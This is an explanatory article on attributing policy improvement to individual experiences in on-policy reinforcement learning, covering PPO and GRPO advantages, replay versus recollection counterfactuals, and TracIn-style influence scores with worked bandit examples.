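# Attributing policy improvement to individual experiences in on-policy reinforcement learning

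## What an experience does in on-policy training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an attempt. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from experience that its current policy has just produced. It gathers a batch of experience, learns from it, discards it and gathers another batch with the changed policy. Engineers train simulated robots, game-playing programs and large language models this way.

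A training run can use millions of experiences. Some improve the policy and others make it worse, and data attribution is the attempt to identify which experiences had which effect. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of this question for on-policy training. They and most later researchers on the question use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

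### One round of PPO

In each round of PPO, the current policy first acts in the environment, often in several copies at once. Each time step of experience is stored as a record, so N copies running for T steps yield NT records. A record holds the state, the action, the reward and the log-probability that the policy gave to the action. The algorithm later adds estimates of the state's value and the action's advantage. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and the buffer is all the records from one round.

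The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its current policy. A second network, the value network, learns to predict it. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, or $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO estimates it, usually by generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

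$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the reward at one step plus the discounted predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current state. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight later $\delta$ terms get. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is $\delta_t$ alone, which keeps noise low but leaves the estimate fully exposed to errors in the value network. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in the value network then no longer bias the gradient, but the estimate includes the effects of later actions and chance. Practitioners usually choose a value in between. With any $\lambda$, the advantage in a record is an estimate and can have the wrong sign.

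The policy gradient is the gradient of expected return with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$, so a small step along it improves the policy. PPO estimates it from the buffer as an average over records:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

Every record contributes one vector to this average. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the recorded action more likely in the recorded state, and the advantage scales it. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and one near zero has almost no effect through this term, however large the reward was. Because one network serves all states, the update also changes action probabilities in states the record provides no evidence about.

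PPO takes more than one step on a buffer. It cuts the buffer into minibatches and passes over it several times, so each record takes part in several gradient steps. The danger is that the policy drifts too far from the one that collected the data, and PPO limits the drift by maximizing a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

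Here $\rho_t$ is the probability that the policy in training now gives to the recorded action, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the buffer, and the clip holds this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.30 when the agent took it. If its advantage is positive, the record pushes the probability up until it passes 0.36, then stops contributing to the policy's update. If the advantage is negative, the record pushes the probability down until it falls below 0.24. Outside this range, the clip removes only pushes that would move the probability further out. If the advantage is positive but other records lower the probability to 0.20, the action's own record still pushes it up. How much a record contributes therefore depends partly on how the other records in the buffer have already changed the policy. Without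 some limit, the method does badly. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

The same records also train the value network, so besides affecting the policy directly, a record can affect later rounds by changing the value predictions used to compute advantages in those rounds. An optional bonus term keeps the policy random enough to explore.

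After the last pass, the algorithm discards the buffer and collects new experience with the updated policy. Off-policy methods instead store old experience and train on it repeatedly. In PPO, a record contributes to the gradient in only one round, and it affects later training only through the changes it made to the networks and the optimizer's state.

### GRPO

For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is one generated response. The reward often comes only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every token, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. The company DeepSeek dropped it. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses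 with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the basic version, every token of the response gets this same advantage. The method keeps the clipped objective and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling.

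*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a variant in which a program checks the final answer and returns 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the advantage as purely a comparison of a response with its peers. This complicates attribution, because removing one response changes how the others affect the same update. For example, if one of the two correct responses is removed and the advantages are recomputed, the other's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.45.

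### Data attribution and the leave-one-out effect

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the training data that produced it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the problem its usual form in machine learning by asking how a model's predictions would change if it had not been trained on a given point. For an agent, Hu and colleagues ask the corresponding question of which experience helps or harms most at the current stage of training.

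An answer needs a target function $f$, a measure of the policy such as its expected return or the probability it gives to one action. Let $\theta$ be the parameters after ordinary training and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after the same training without experience $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\theta) - f(\theta_{-z})$$

When a higher $f$ is better, a positive effect means that the experience helped, and a negative effect means that the policy would have been better without it. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order but puts a minus sign in front of the target, which gives the same sign.

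The standard procedure for measuring leave-one-out effects, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is to train on all the data, then remove each data point separately and retrain. Koh and Liang call this prohibitively slow even for ordinary classifiers. The PPO experiments on simulated robots ran for a million time steps per task, so a full set of leave-one-out effects for one run would take a million further runs. This is why researchers are interested in influence scores, which estimate how much an experience changed the target. *Concept Influence* (2026) sorts attribution methods into those that retrain on subsets of the data and those that estimate the result of retraining from gradients. Most methods for reinforcement learning are gradient-based.

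Influence functions should agree well with actual retraining for models with a strongly convex training loss (one with a single lowest point). For neural networks the two can differ, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) investigates why.

### Why methods for fixed datasets do not carry over

Koh and Liang assumed a fixed training set, where removing one labelled image leaves the others unchanged. In on-policy training, removing a record also changes the data collected later. Removing one record from round 3, for example, slightly changes the policy at the end of that round. In round 4 the policy then chooses somewhat different actions and reaches different states, so the round 4 buffer holds different records, which change the policy for round 5.

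A record thus influences training in two ways. It shifts the parameters, so every later gradient step starts and ends at a different point, even on the same data. Liu and colleagues call this the optimization effect. The shifted parameters also change which data the agent collects from then on, which is the sampling effect. In a real run the two effects interact, because the new data change the updates, which in turn change the data collected next.

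A bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown chances of paying out, is enough to show both routes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) uses a bandit with two arms. Its update rule raises the log-odds of a rewarded arm by the step size divided by the probability with which the learner picked it. If the learner starts at even odds with a step size of 0.5, pulls arm 1 and wins, the log-odds of arm 1 rise by 1 and its probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73. Without that observation, the probability would still be 0.50 at the next pull. Measuring what the first pull contributed requires deciding whether to keep the logged second pull (a replay counterfactual) or let the altered learner pull again (a recollection counterfactual). These two methods give the same answer on a fixed dataset but can give different answers here.

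Influence functions do not fit PPO well because they assume parameters that minimize a loss over one dataset, whereas PPO takes a limited number of steps on each of many buffers and never returns to old ones. Methods that follow training step by step can handle the changing parameters, but they treat later data as fixed. Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may compound exponentially over rounds, and note that gradients do not pass directly through sampling because it is random and not differentiable. There is also no fixed equivalent of a classifier's held-out test set, because the states on which one would judge a policy depend on the policy. Hu and colleagues confine their method to one round at a time because the buffer is complete before the round's first gradient step, which avoids most of these problems.

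### Credit for the reward and influence on the policy

Data attribution sounds much like an older problem in reinforcement learning, temporal credit assignment, which means deciding which actions within a rollout deserve credit for its reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Credit assignment concerns how an agent's action affects what follows in the environment, whereas data attribution concerns how training on a record changes the policy.

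The advantage connects the two problems because it is a common measure of credit and also scales a record's gradient. Mistakes in assigning credit therefore become mistakes in the update. Pignatelli and colleagues give a small example in which the agent's first action alone determines whether it gets the reward. A record of a later action can still change the policy if an error in the value network gives that action a nonzero advantage.

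Luck can make credit and influence differ even without any such error. For example, an agent on ice makes a single move. Moving right reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, with probability 0.9. Moving left reaches it only if a gust of wind carries the agent there, which happens with probability 0.1. The policy picks each direction half the time, so the value of the starting state is 0.5, and the value network predicts exactly that. The true advantage of moving right is +0.4 and of moving left −0.4.

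Now the agent moves left and the gust takes it to the goal. The move deserves no credit for the reward, because it made the reward less likely. But the record's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training on it makes moving left more likely. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of moving right, one gradient step of size 1 on this record lowers the probability of moving right from 0.50 to 0.44 and the expected return from 0.50 to 0.45. The other possible records have the following effects.

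| Move | Outcome | True advantage (credit) | Advantage in the record | Change in expected return after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Reaches the goal | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Right | Misses | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Left | Reaches the goal by luck | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.05 |
| Left | Misses | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.05 |

A bad move that fails gets no credit, but its record helps because it trains the policy to avoid the move. When a good move fails by bad luck, the move deserves credit but its record does harm. In this example, a record's influence is positive exactly when the recorded advantage has the same sign as the true advantage. Harmful records arise only by chance. They make up about one in ten of the records the policy collects, and the helpful records outweigh them.

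Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation task. The records with the most negative scores included poor moves with high positive advantage estimates and good moves with negative ones.

The loss of 0.05 is the effect of one update. A policy trained on the lucky record will move left more often in the next round. Nine in ten of those moves will miss, and training on their records will push the policy back towards the right. After enough rounds, it will usually have caught up with a policy that never trained on the lucky record. An experience that was harmful over one round can therefore have an effect close to zero over the whole run.

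## Stating the question before computing a score

The lucky move on the ice harms the policy over one round and has almost no effect over a long run. Both statements are true because they answer different questions. According to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), an influence has no definite value until someone chooses the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training example, and the process that trains the comparison model. Two researchers who choose differently can each compute the exact influence of every example and still rank the examples differently.

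In on-policy training, the process that trains the comparison model also has to supply its data. Rege therefore sorts attribution methods by the unit of experience they score, how they treat the data collected afterwards, and their target function.

### The unit and the target

Researchers have scored units of different sizes. Liu and colleagues remove one appearance of a record in one minibatch. If PPO passes over the buffer ten times, removing the record from one gradient step leaves its other nine appearances in place. They also keep dividing the minibatch's summed gradient by the original batch size, so the remaining records gain no weight. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters whole language-model rollouts out of the PPO buffer. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) scores training prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),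 where a program can check the answers. A prompt's score averages over the responses the policy might give, so a prompt can help on average and still produce a harmful rollout.

Rege's unit is the occurrence, meaning one experience at the moment when the learner trained on it. The same content at another moment counts as a different occurrence because its effect can differ. In the two-armed bandit with a step size of 0.5, the first win on arm 1 raised the probability of choosing that arm from 0.50 to 0.73. A second win immediately afterwards leaves an identical record but raises the probability only to 0.84, about half the earlier increase. The first win also made the second more likely.

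In PPO the difference can be larger. A reward that the value network failed to predict in round 3 may be predicted accurately by round 50, and the same state, action and reward then yield an advantage near zero. An experience in the last round also has no later data to affect. Some methods for language models remove every occurrence of a training sample and give them all one score, even if the sample helped early on and had no effect later.

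"Removing" an occurrence also needs a definition. Rege sets the weight of its update to zero, so the learner does not train on it, but leaves the event in the history. The agent still took the action, and the rest of the rollout still followed from it. What would have happened if the agent had acted differently is a question of temporal credit assignment. For GRPO, one must also decide whether to recompute the advantages of the other responses in the group.

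Rege allows the target to be any function of the parameters at the end of training. Hu and colleagues judge recent records by their effect on a nearby checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. *Data-Efficient RLVR* uses performance on a small part of the training data, set aside as test prompts. The target also restricts how one can treat later data. If the target is the reward the agent collects in later rounds, and those rounds are kept as logged, every earlier experience has exactly zero influence.

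### Replay and recollection

Number the rounds from 1 to $T$. In round $s$ the learner has parameters $\theta_s$, receives the experience $z_s$ and makes the update

$$\theta_{s+1} = U_s(\theta_s, z_s, w_s)$$

where $w_s$ is a weight on the experience, normally 1. In the bandit, $z_s$ is a single pull. For PPO it can be the whole buffer, with the weight attached to one record in it. The probability of the next experience is $K_s^{\theta_s}(z_s \mid z_{1:s-1})$, where $z_{1:s-1}$ is everything that came before. This probability depends on the learner's parameters because the learner chooses the actions.

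To score the occurrence in round $t$, we set its weight to $1+\varepsilon$ and leave all other weights at 1. We write $\theta^\varepsilon$ for the resulting parameters and $F$ for the target. At $\varepsilon = -1$, the occurrence adds nothing to the update.

A replay counterfactual feeds the altered learner the same logged experiences $z_{1:T}$ as before. The replay influence is the rate at which the target changes as the weight rises:

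$$I^{\text{rep}}_t(z_{1:T}) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, F\big(\theta^{\varepsilon}_{T+1}(z_{1:T})\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

A recollection counterfactual keeps only the history up to and including the occurrence, $h = z_{1:t}$, and lets the altered learner gather the rest. Call one possible set of later experiences a continuation, $c = z_{t+1:T}$. The altered learner meets it with probability

$$Q^{\varepsilon}(c \mid h) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} K_s^{\theta^{\varepsilon}_s}(z_s \mid z_{1:s-1})$$

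The expected target, and the recollection influence that follows from it, are

$$\Psi^{\varepsilon}(h) = \sum_{c} Q^{\varepsilon}(c \mid h)\, F\big(\theta^{\varepsilon}_{T+1}(h,c)\big), \qquad I^{\text{rec}}_t(h) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\Psi^{\varepsilon}(h)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

Rege calls this the conditional interventional influence. A positive value means slightly more weight on the occurrence raises the target, so the experience helped. The leave-one-out effect under recollection, $\Psi^{0}(h) - \Psi^{-1}(h)$, removes the occurrence's entire weight at once. The derivative approximates this effect to first order.

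Averaging over continuations matters because two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can end with different policies, so a single rerun without the experience mixes the experience's effect with chance variation between runs. Liu and colleagues write their leave-one-out effect as a difference between two final policies and do not average over the ways training could have continued.

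In other respects, their effect is on the recollection side, because they let the removal change what the agent samples later. In an earlier workshop paper, four of the same researchers kept the later buffers fixed, and Rege classes that version as replay. Both versions follow an experience across several rounds, so how many rounds to cover is a separate choice from whether to let the data change. A replay score can follow an experience to the end of training and still leave out what the altered agent would have done differently.

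### Splitting the recollection influence

The weight on the occurrence enters $\Psi^{\varepsilon}$ in two places. It changes the probability of each continuation, and it changes the final parameters that each continuation leads to. Rege's decomposition comes from applying the product rule to each term of the sum:

$$I^{\text{rec}}_t(h) = \sum_c Q^{0}(c\mid h)\, \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} F\big(\theta^{\varepsilon}_{T+1}(h,c)\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} + \sum_c \dot Q(c\mid h)\, F\big(\theta_{T+1}(h,c)\big)$$

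Here $\dot Q(c \mid h)$ is the derivative of the continuation's probability at $\varepsilon = 0$. The derivative inside the left-hand sum is the replay influence for that continuation, and the sum weights it by how likely the continuation was in the unaltered run. The result is

$$I^{\text{rec}}_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[I^{\text{rep}}_t(Z_{1:T}) \mid h\big] + \sum_c \dot Q(c\mid h)\, F\big(\theta_{T+1}(h,c)\big)$$

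Recollection influence is thus expected replay influence plus a correction for the shift in future data. Liu and colleagues call expected replay the optimization effect and the correction the sampling effect. On a fixed dataset, $\dot Q$ is zero, so the two counterfactuals agree.

Probabilities sum to one, so the values of $\dot Q$ sum to zero, and subtracting a constant from $F$ leaves the correction unchanged. The correction depends on whether the continuations that become more likely end with a better policy than those that become less likely. If all the continuations end with equally good policies, the correction is zero, even if the experience changes later data a great deal.

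Rege also splits the correction into one contribution for each later round. Three quantities limit a round's contribution: how far the altered weight has moved the parameters by then, how strongly the next experience depends on the parameters, and how much the final result depends on that experience. If any of them is zero, the round contributes nothing. This breakdown also bounds the error from letting the data change in response for only a few rounds, which is relevant to choosing an attribution window.

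### An experience that replay and recollection score with opposite signs

The correction can reverse the sign of a score. Rege proves this for a two-round bandit, and a numerical example shows how it happens.

After round 1, the agent picks arm 1 with probability 0.5. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, and arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The target is the expected reward of the final policy, which is $0.9 + 0.1p$ if that policy picks arm 1 with probability $p$. If the arm the agent pulls in round 2 gives a reward of 1, the log-odds of picking that arm rise by 1.5 divided by the probability with which the agent picked it, here $1.5/0.5 = 3$. If the reward is 0, the policy doesn't change.

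Suppose the experience in round 1 was a win on arm 1, which raised the log-odds of arm 1. The table gives the three possible outcomes of round 2. The last two columns are rates per unit of log-odds gained in round 1.

| Outcome of round 2 | Probability | Final probability of arm 1 | Final expected reward | Replay influence | Change in the outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.9953 | −0.0023 | +0.250 |
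| Arm 0 pays | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.9047 | −0.0023 | −0.225 |
| Arm 0 pays nothing | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.9500 | +0.0250 | −0.025 |

The replay influence is negative whenever the second pull earns a reward, because the update divides by the probability of the pulled arm. Adding a small amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of arm 1 before round 2 raises its probability $p$ by $\delta/4$, so $1/p$ falls by $\delta$. If the agent then pulls arm 1 and earns a reward, the step towards arm 1 is smaller by $1.5\delta$, and the log-odds of arm 1 end $0.5\delta$ lower than they would have been without the addition. If the agent pulls arm 0 and earns a reward, the step towards arm 0 is larger by $1.5\delta$, because that arm had become less likely, and the log-odds of arm 1 again end $0.5\delta$ lower. If the pull earns no reward, the log-odds keep the $\delta$ added before round 2.

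Weighting the three replay influences by their probabilities gives an expected replay influence of −0.0009. The win on arm 1 was therefore slightly harmful when judged on logged data.

Recollection adds the fact that an agent that favours arm 1 more is more likely to pull it. Pulling arm 1 leads to a final policy worth 0.9953, while a paying pull of arm 0 leads to one worth 0.9047. Multiplying each change in probability by the final expected reward gives a correction of

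$$0.250 \times 0.9953 - 0.225 \times 0.9047 - 0.025 \times 0.9500 \approx +0.0215$$

The recollection influence is therefore about +0.0206, or +0.021, and the same win on arm 1 helped.

Rege's appendix has the same structure and specifies round 1. The agent starts with probability 1/4 on arm 1, uses a step size of $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.27$, pulls arm 1 and receives a reward. This raises the log-odds by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the probability to exactly 1/2. The appendix takes the final probability of arm 1 as its target, so its values have the same signs as those for expected reward here but are ten times as large. The theorem covers any second step size above 1, provided that arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 does so almost as often. For a second step size of 1.5, the appendix's formulas give a minimum reward probability for arm 0 of about 0.83. Below that, unrewarded pulls are common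 enough to make expected replay positive, and the reversal disappears.

These derivatives describe the effect of small changes, but the reversal also holds when the whole experience is removed. Without the win in round 1, the agent would enter round 2 with probability 1/4 on arm 1. Replaying the logged second pulls from there gives an average final reward of 0.9528, against 0.9523 with the win, so under replay, deleting the record appears to help slightly. If the agent instead collects its own second pull, the average falls to 0.9296. Filtering the data by replay score would therefore delete an experience that raises the average final reward by about 0.023.

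Under the update rule in Rege's paper, a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and the proof starts from a win on the better arm. So the different intuition in the main text, that a reward of zero corrects the learner, cannot be the mechanism.

The example is built to produce a reversal. The steps are very large, the learner takes only two of them, and the two arms are almost equally good. The example shows that a replay score can have the wrong sign when used to answer the recollection question, but not how often this happens in PPO.

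### What logged data can reveal

Rege shows that, in general, no amount of information about replay is enough to recover the correction. The proof holds even when the analyst knows the probability of every continuation in the unaltered run and, for each continuation, the final target at every value of the weight.

The counterexample has two rounds. The learner's state $\theta$ after round 1 equals $\varepsilon$, which is 0 in the unaltered run. In round 2 the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a property of the environment and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The final target is the returned number. In the unaltered run both outcomes have probability 1/2, whatever $\gamma$ is. Replay fixes the returned number in advance, so the curve is flat and the replay influence is zero for every $\gamma$.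 Under recollection the influence is $\gamma/4$. Environments with $\gamma = 4$ and $\gamma = -4$ therefore look identical to the analyst, yet the experience has an influence of +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

The unaltered run provides no evidence of how the environment would respond to a learner in a different state, because the learner in that run is in state 0 at that point.

The problem goes away if the learner can affect the future only through its actions. Rege calls this the action-only class. Each experience then consists of a context $x$ (the state or prompt), an action $a$ and a reward $r$, with probability

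$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) \times p_s(x \mid \text{past}) \times p_s(r \mid x, a, \text{past})$$

Contexts and rewards may depend on anything that has already happened, including the agent's past actions, but not directly on its parameters. A robot simulator meets this condition, as does a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. A language model that grades its own responses does not, because its parameters affect the reward directly as well as through the response. Rege's negative result for such cases concerns a dependence that the analyst does not know, so the influence might still be computable if the grading rule is fully known.

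Within the class, the unknown parts of the environment cancel when one divides the altered learner's probability of a continuation by the original learner's. Only the policy's own probabilities remain:

$$\frac{Q^{\varepsilon}(c\mid h)}{Q^{0}(c\mid h)} = \Lambda^{\varepsilon}(c;h) = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta^{\varepsilon}_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

The analyst replays each continuation of the unaltered run with the altered weight, multiplies the final target by the ratio of the continuation's probability in the altered run to its probability in the unaltered run, and averages the results. In the bandit, removing the win from round 1 lowers the probability of arm 1 in round 2 from 0.50 to 0.25. Continuations in which the agent pulled arm 1 get a ratio of $0.25/0.50 = 0.5$, and the others get $0.75/0.50 = 1.5$. The reweighted average of the replayed final rewards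 is 0.9296, exactly what collecting new data would give.

The method requires the analyst to know the update rule and the policy's action probabilities, and to be able to compute the target from the distribution of the unaltered run. It also requires overlap, meaning that any continuation the altered learner could produce must have had some chance of occurring in the original run. A language model that samples only from its few most likely tokens can violate overlap, because a small change in the parameters may make it possible to sample a token that previously had probability zero.

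The theorem concerns what the distribution of continuations determines, but an actual training run provides only one continuation, and estimating an average requires many from the same history. The product of the ratios can also become very large over long continuations. If the altered policy makes each of 1,000 later actions 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and a few continuations can dominate the average. Rege leaves practical estimators to later work. The method in *Data-Efficient RLVR* is close to this approach because it estimates influence from stored rollouts without generating new ones, but Rege treats it as a substitute for the recollection influence and does not prove that the two agree.

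### When steps are small

Rege's more encouraging result concerns small steps. It covers the two-armed bandit and requires that every probability in the unaltered run stays between $c$ and $1-c$ for some positive $c$ below one half, and that no step size exceeds $c/(1-c)$. The gap between recollection and expected replay then satisfies

$$\big|I^{\text{rec}}_t - \mathbb{E}[I^{\text{rep}}_t \mid h]\big| \;\le\; \eta_t\, S\, \frac{n\,L_F}{16c^3}$$

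where $\eta_t$ is the step size in round $t$, $n$ is the number of later rounds, $S$ is the sum of their step sizes, and $L_F$ is the largest rate at which the target changes with the policy's probability. The conditions guarantee that later updates never amplify the disturbance from round $t$. The experience moves the policy by an amount proportional to $\eta_t$, so the probabilities of later experiences shift by an amount of the same order. Those later experiences can change the final policy only in proportion to their own step sizes. The product is of order $\eta^2$.

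An experience's influence is proportional to $\eta_t$, so the relative error from using replay shrinks in proportion to the step size, not its square. Repeating the worked example with smaller second steps shows this. All values are again per unit of log-odds gained in round 1.

| Step size in round 2 | Expected replay influence | Correction for the shift in data | Recollection influence |
|---|---|---|---|
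| 1.5 | −0.0009 | +0.0215 | +0.0206 |
| 0.15 | +0.0210 | +0.0035 | +0.0245 |
| 0.015 | +0.0246 | +0.0004 | +0.0250 |

At a step size of 0.15, replay has the right sign and captures 86% of the recollection influence, and at 0.015 it captures more than 98%. The theorem does not cover the step size of 1.5 for any choice of $c$, because $c/(1-c)$ is always below 1.

The number of rounds matters as much as the step size. With $c = 0.25$, step sizes of 0.1 and the two arms of the example, the bound is 0.004 when one round follows the experience and 40 when 100 rounds do. The target can only lie between 0.9 and 1, so the gap may still be small, but the bound gives replay no useful guarantee over a long run. The requirement on probabilities is also hard to meet, since successful training usually drives some of them towards 0 or 1.

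The sampling effect could be smaller or larger in PPO than in this bandit. PPO's clipping and small learning rates limit how far one record can move the policy. But a run has many rounds, each with many gradient steps, and a small change in an early action can lead a robot or a language model into quite different states. Liu and colleagues found that the sampling effect was the smaller part of the influence in the settings they studied, and they leave open when it becomes dominant.

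## Scoring the experiences in a single buffer

Replay and recollection give the same result when the attribution window is one round and the target is the policy at the end of that round, because the buffer is already complete when the updates begin. Hu and colleagues work under these conditions, estimating how much each record contributed to the change from $\theta^{(k)}$, the parameters at the start of round $k$, to $\theta^{(k+1)}$, the parameters at the end. Their method adapts TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced for supervised learning in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*.

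### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues follow a model's loss on one test example through training. If each gradient step uses a single training example, they can credit that example with the whole change in loss at that step and add up its credits over the run. The credits of all the training examples then sum exactly to the total fall in loss on the test example.

Real training uses minibatches, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact change from one step among 64 examples. A first-order Taylor expansion makes the division possible. Let $f$ be the target, which for now is something to lower, such as the test loss. Let $\ell$ be the training loss, $\eta_j$ the learning rate at step $j$, and $b$ the size of the minibatch $\mathcal{B}_j$. Plain gradient descent makes the update

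$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \frac{\eta_j}{b}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_j, z)$$

For a small step, the change in the target is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)\cdot(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j)$$

Substituting the update gives the fall in the target as a sum with one term per example:

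$$f(\theta_j) - f(\theta_{j+1}) \approx \frac{\eta_j}{b}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_j, z)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)$$

Each example gets its own term, and its TracIn score adds these terms over all the steps it took part in:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_j} \frac{\eta_j}{b}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_j, z)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)$$

The dot product is positive when a small step on this example alone would also lower the target. It grows with the lengths of the two gradients as well as their alignment, so an example with a very large gradient can score high even if it is only loosely related to the target.

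The expansion ignores terms of order $\eta^2$. Pruthi and colleagues tested this approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a relative error generally below 10% when training GPT-2. Both tests support the Taylor approximation for single steps of supervised training, but they don't establish that a sum of such terms predicts the result of retraining without the example.

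### The score for one round of PPO

Hu and colleagues keep the sum but restrict it to the steps of one round. The score of record $z_i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in \mathcal{B}^{(k)}_j} \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta^{(k)}_j),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta^{(k)}_j, z_i) \big\rangle$$

where $L(\theta, z_i)$ is the record's term in PPO's clipped objective and the angle brackets denote a dot product. In their experiments on standard control tasks, a buffer holds 2,048 records, a minibatch 64, and PPO passes over the buffer ten times. A round therefore has 320 gradient steps, and each record takes part in ten of them.

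The formula leaves out the learning rate and the batch size. Both are constant within a round, so the ranking of the records stays the same, but a score no longer gives the size of the change in the target. The score also covers only the policy's objective, so it excludes a record's effect on the value network, even though that effect will shape the advantages in later rounds.

The sign of a score depends on the two quantities whose gradients are multiplied. If training should raise both, or lower both, a positive product means that the record helped. In Hu and colleagues' score, PPO's objective and the chosen target should both rise, so positive means helpful. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* multiplies two loss gradients, so positive means helpful there too. Liu and colleagues restate the local score with the gradient of a loss and the gradient of a target that should rise, so they put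 a minus sign in front. Wang and colleagues define an example's value through the change in validation loss, so their formula gives a helpful example a negative value. Yet they describe the data they remove as negatively valued. Anyone who applies their formula as printed and then deletes the negative examples would delete the helpful ones.

### Two targets

The first target is the log-probability of one action in one state:

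$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This target is for explaining a particular behaviour. In a driving simulator, for example, Hu and colleagues examine the action of slowing down in a state where the car is close behind another. A positive score means a record made this action more likely, whether or not the action was good. Records from other states can also have high scores, because the policy uses the same network for every state.

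The second target concerns return. Hu and colleagues give two reasons against directly using the natural choice, the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a rollout and $R(\tau)$ is its return. First, there is no fixed test set, because the rollouts in the expectation come from the policy under evaluation. Second, the returns of individual rollouts vary a great deal, which makes the scores noisy.

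In the one-move problem on the ice, with its even odds of moving left or right, advantages give a less noisy gradient estimate than raw returns. The average gradient is 0.2 whether each record's gradient is weighted by its raw return (1 or 0) or its advantage (+0.5 or −0.5). But the standard deviation across records is 0.29 with raw returns and 0.15 with advantages, so raw returns would need nearly four times as many records for the same precision.

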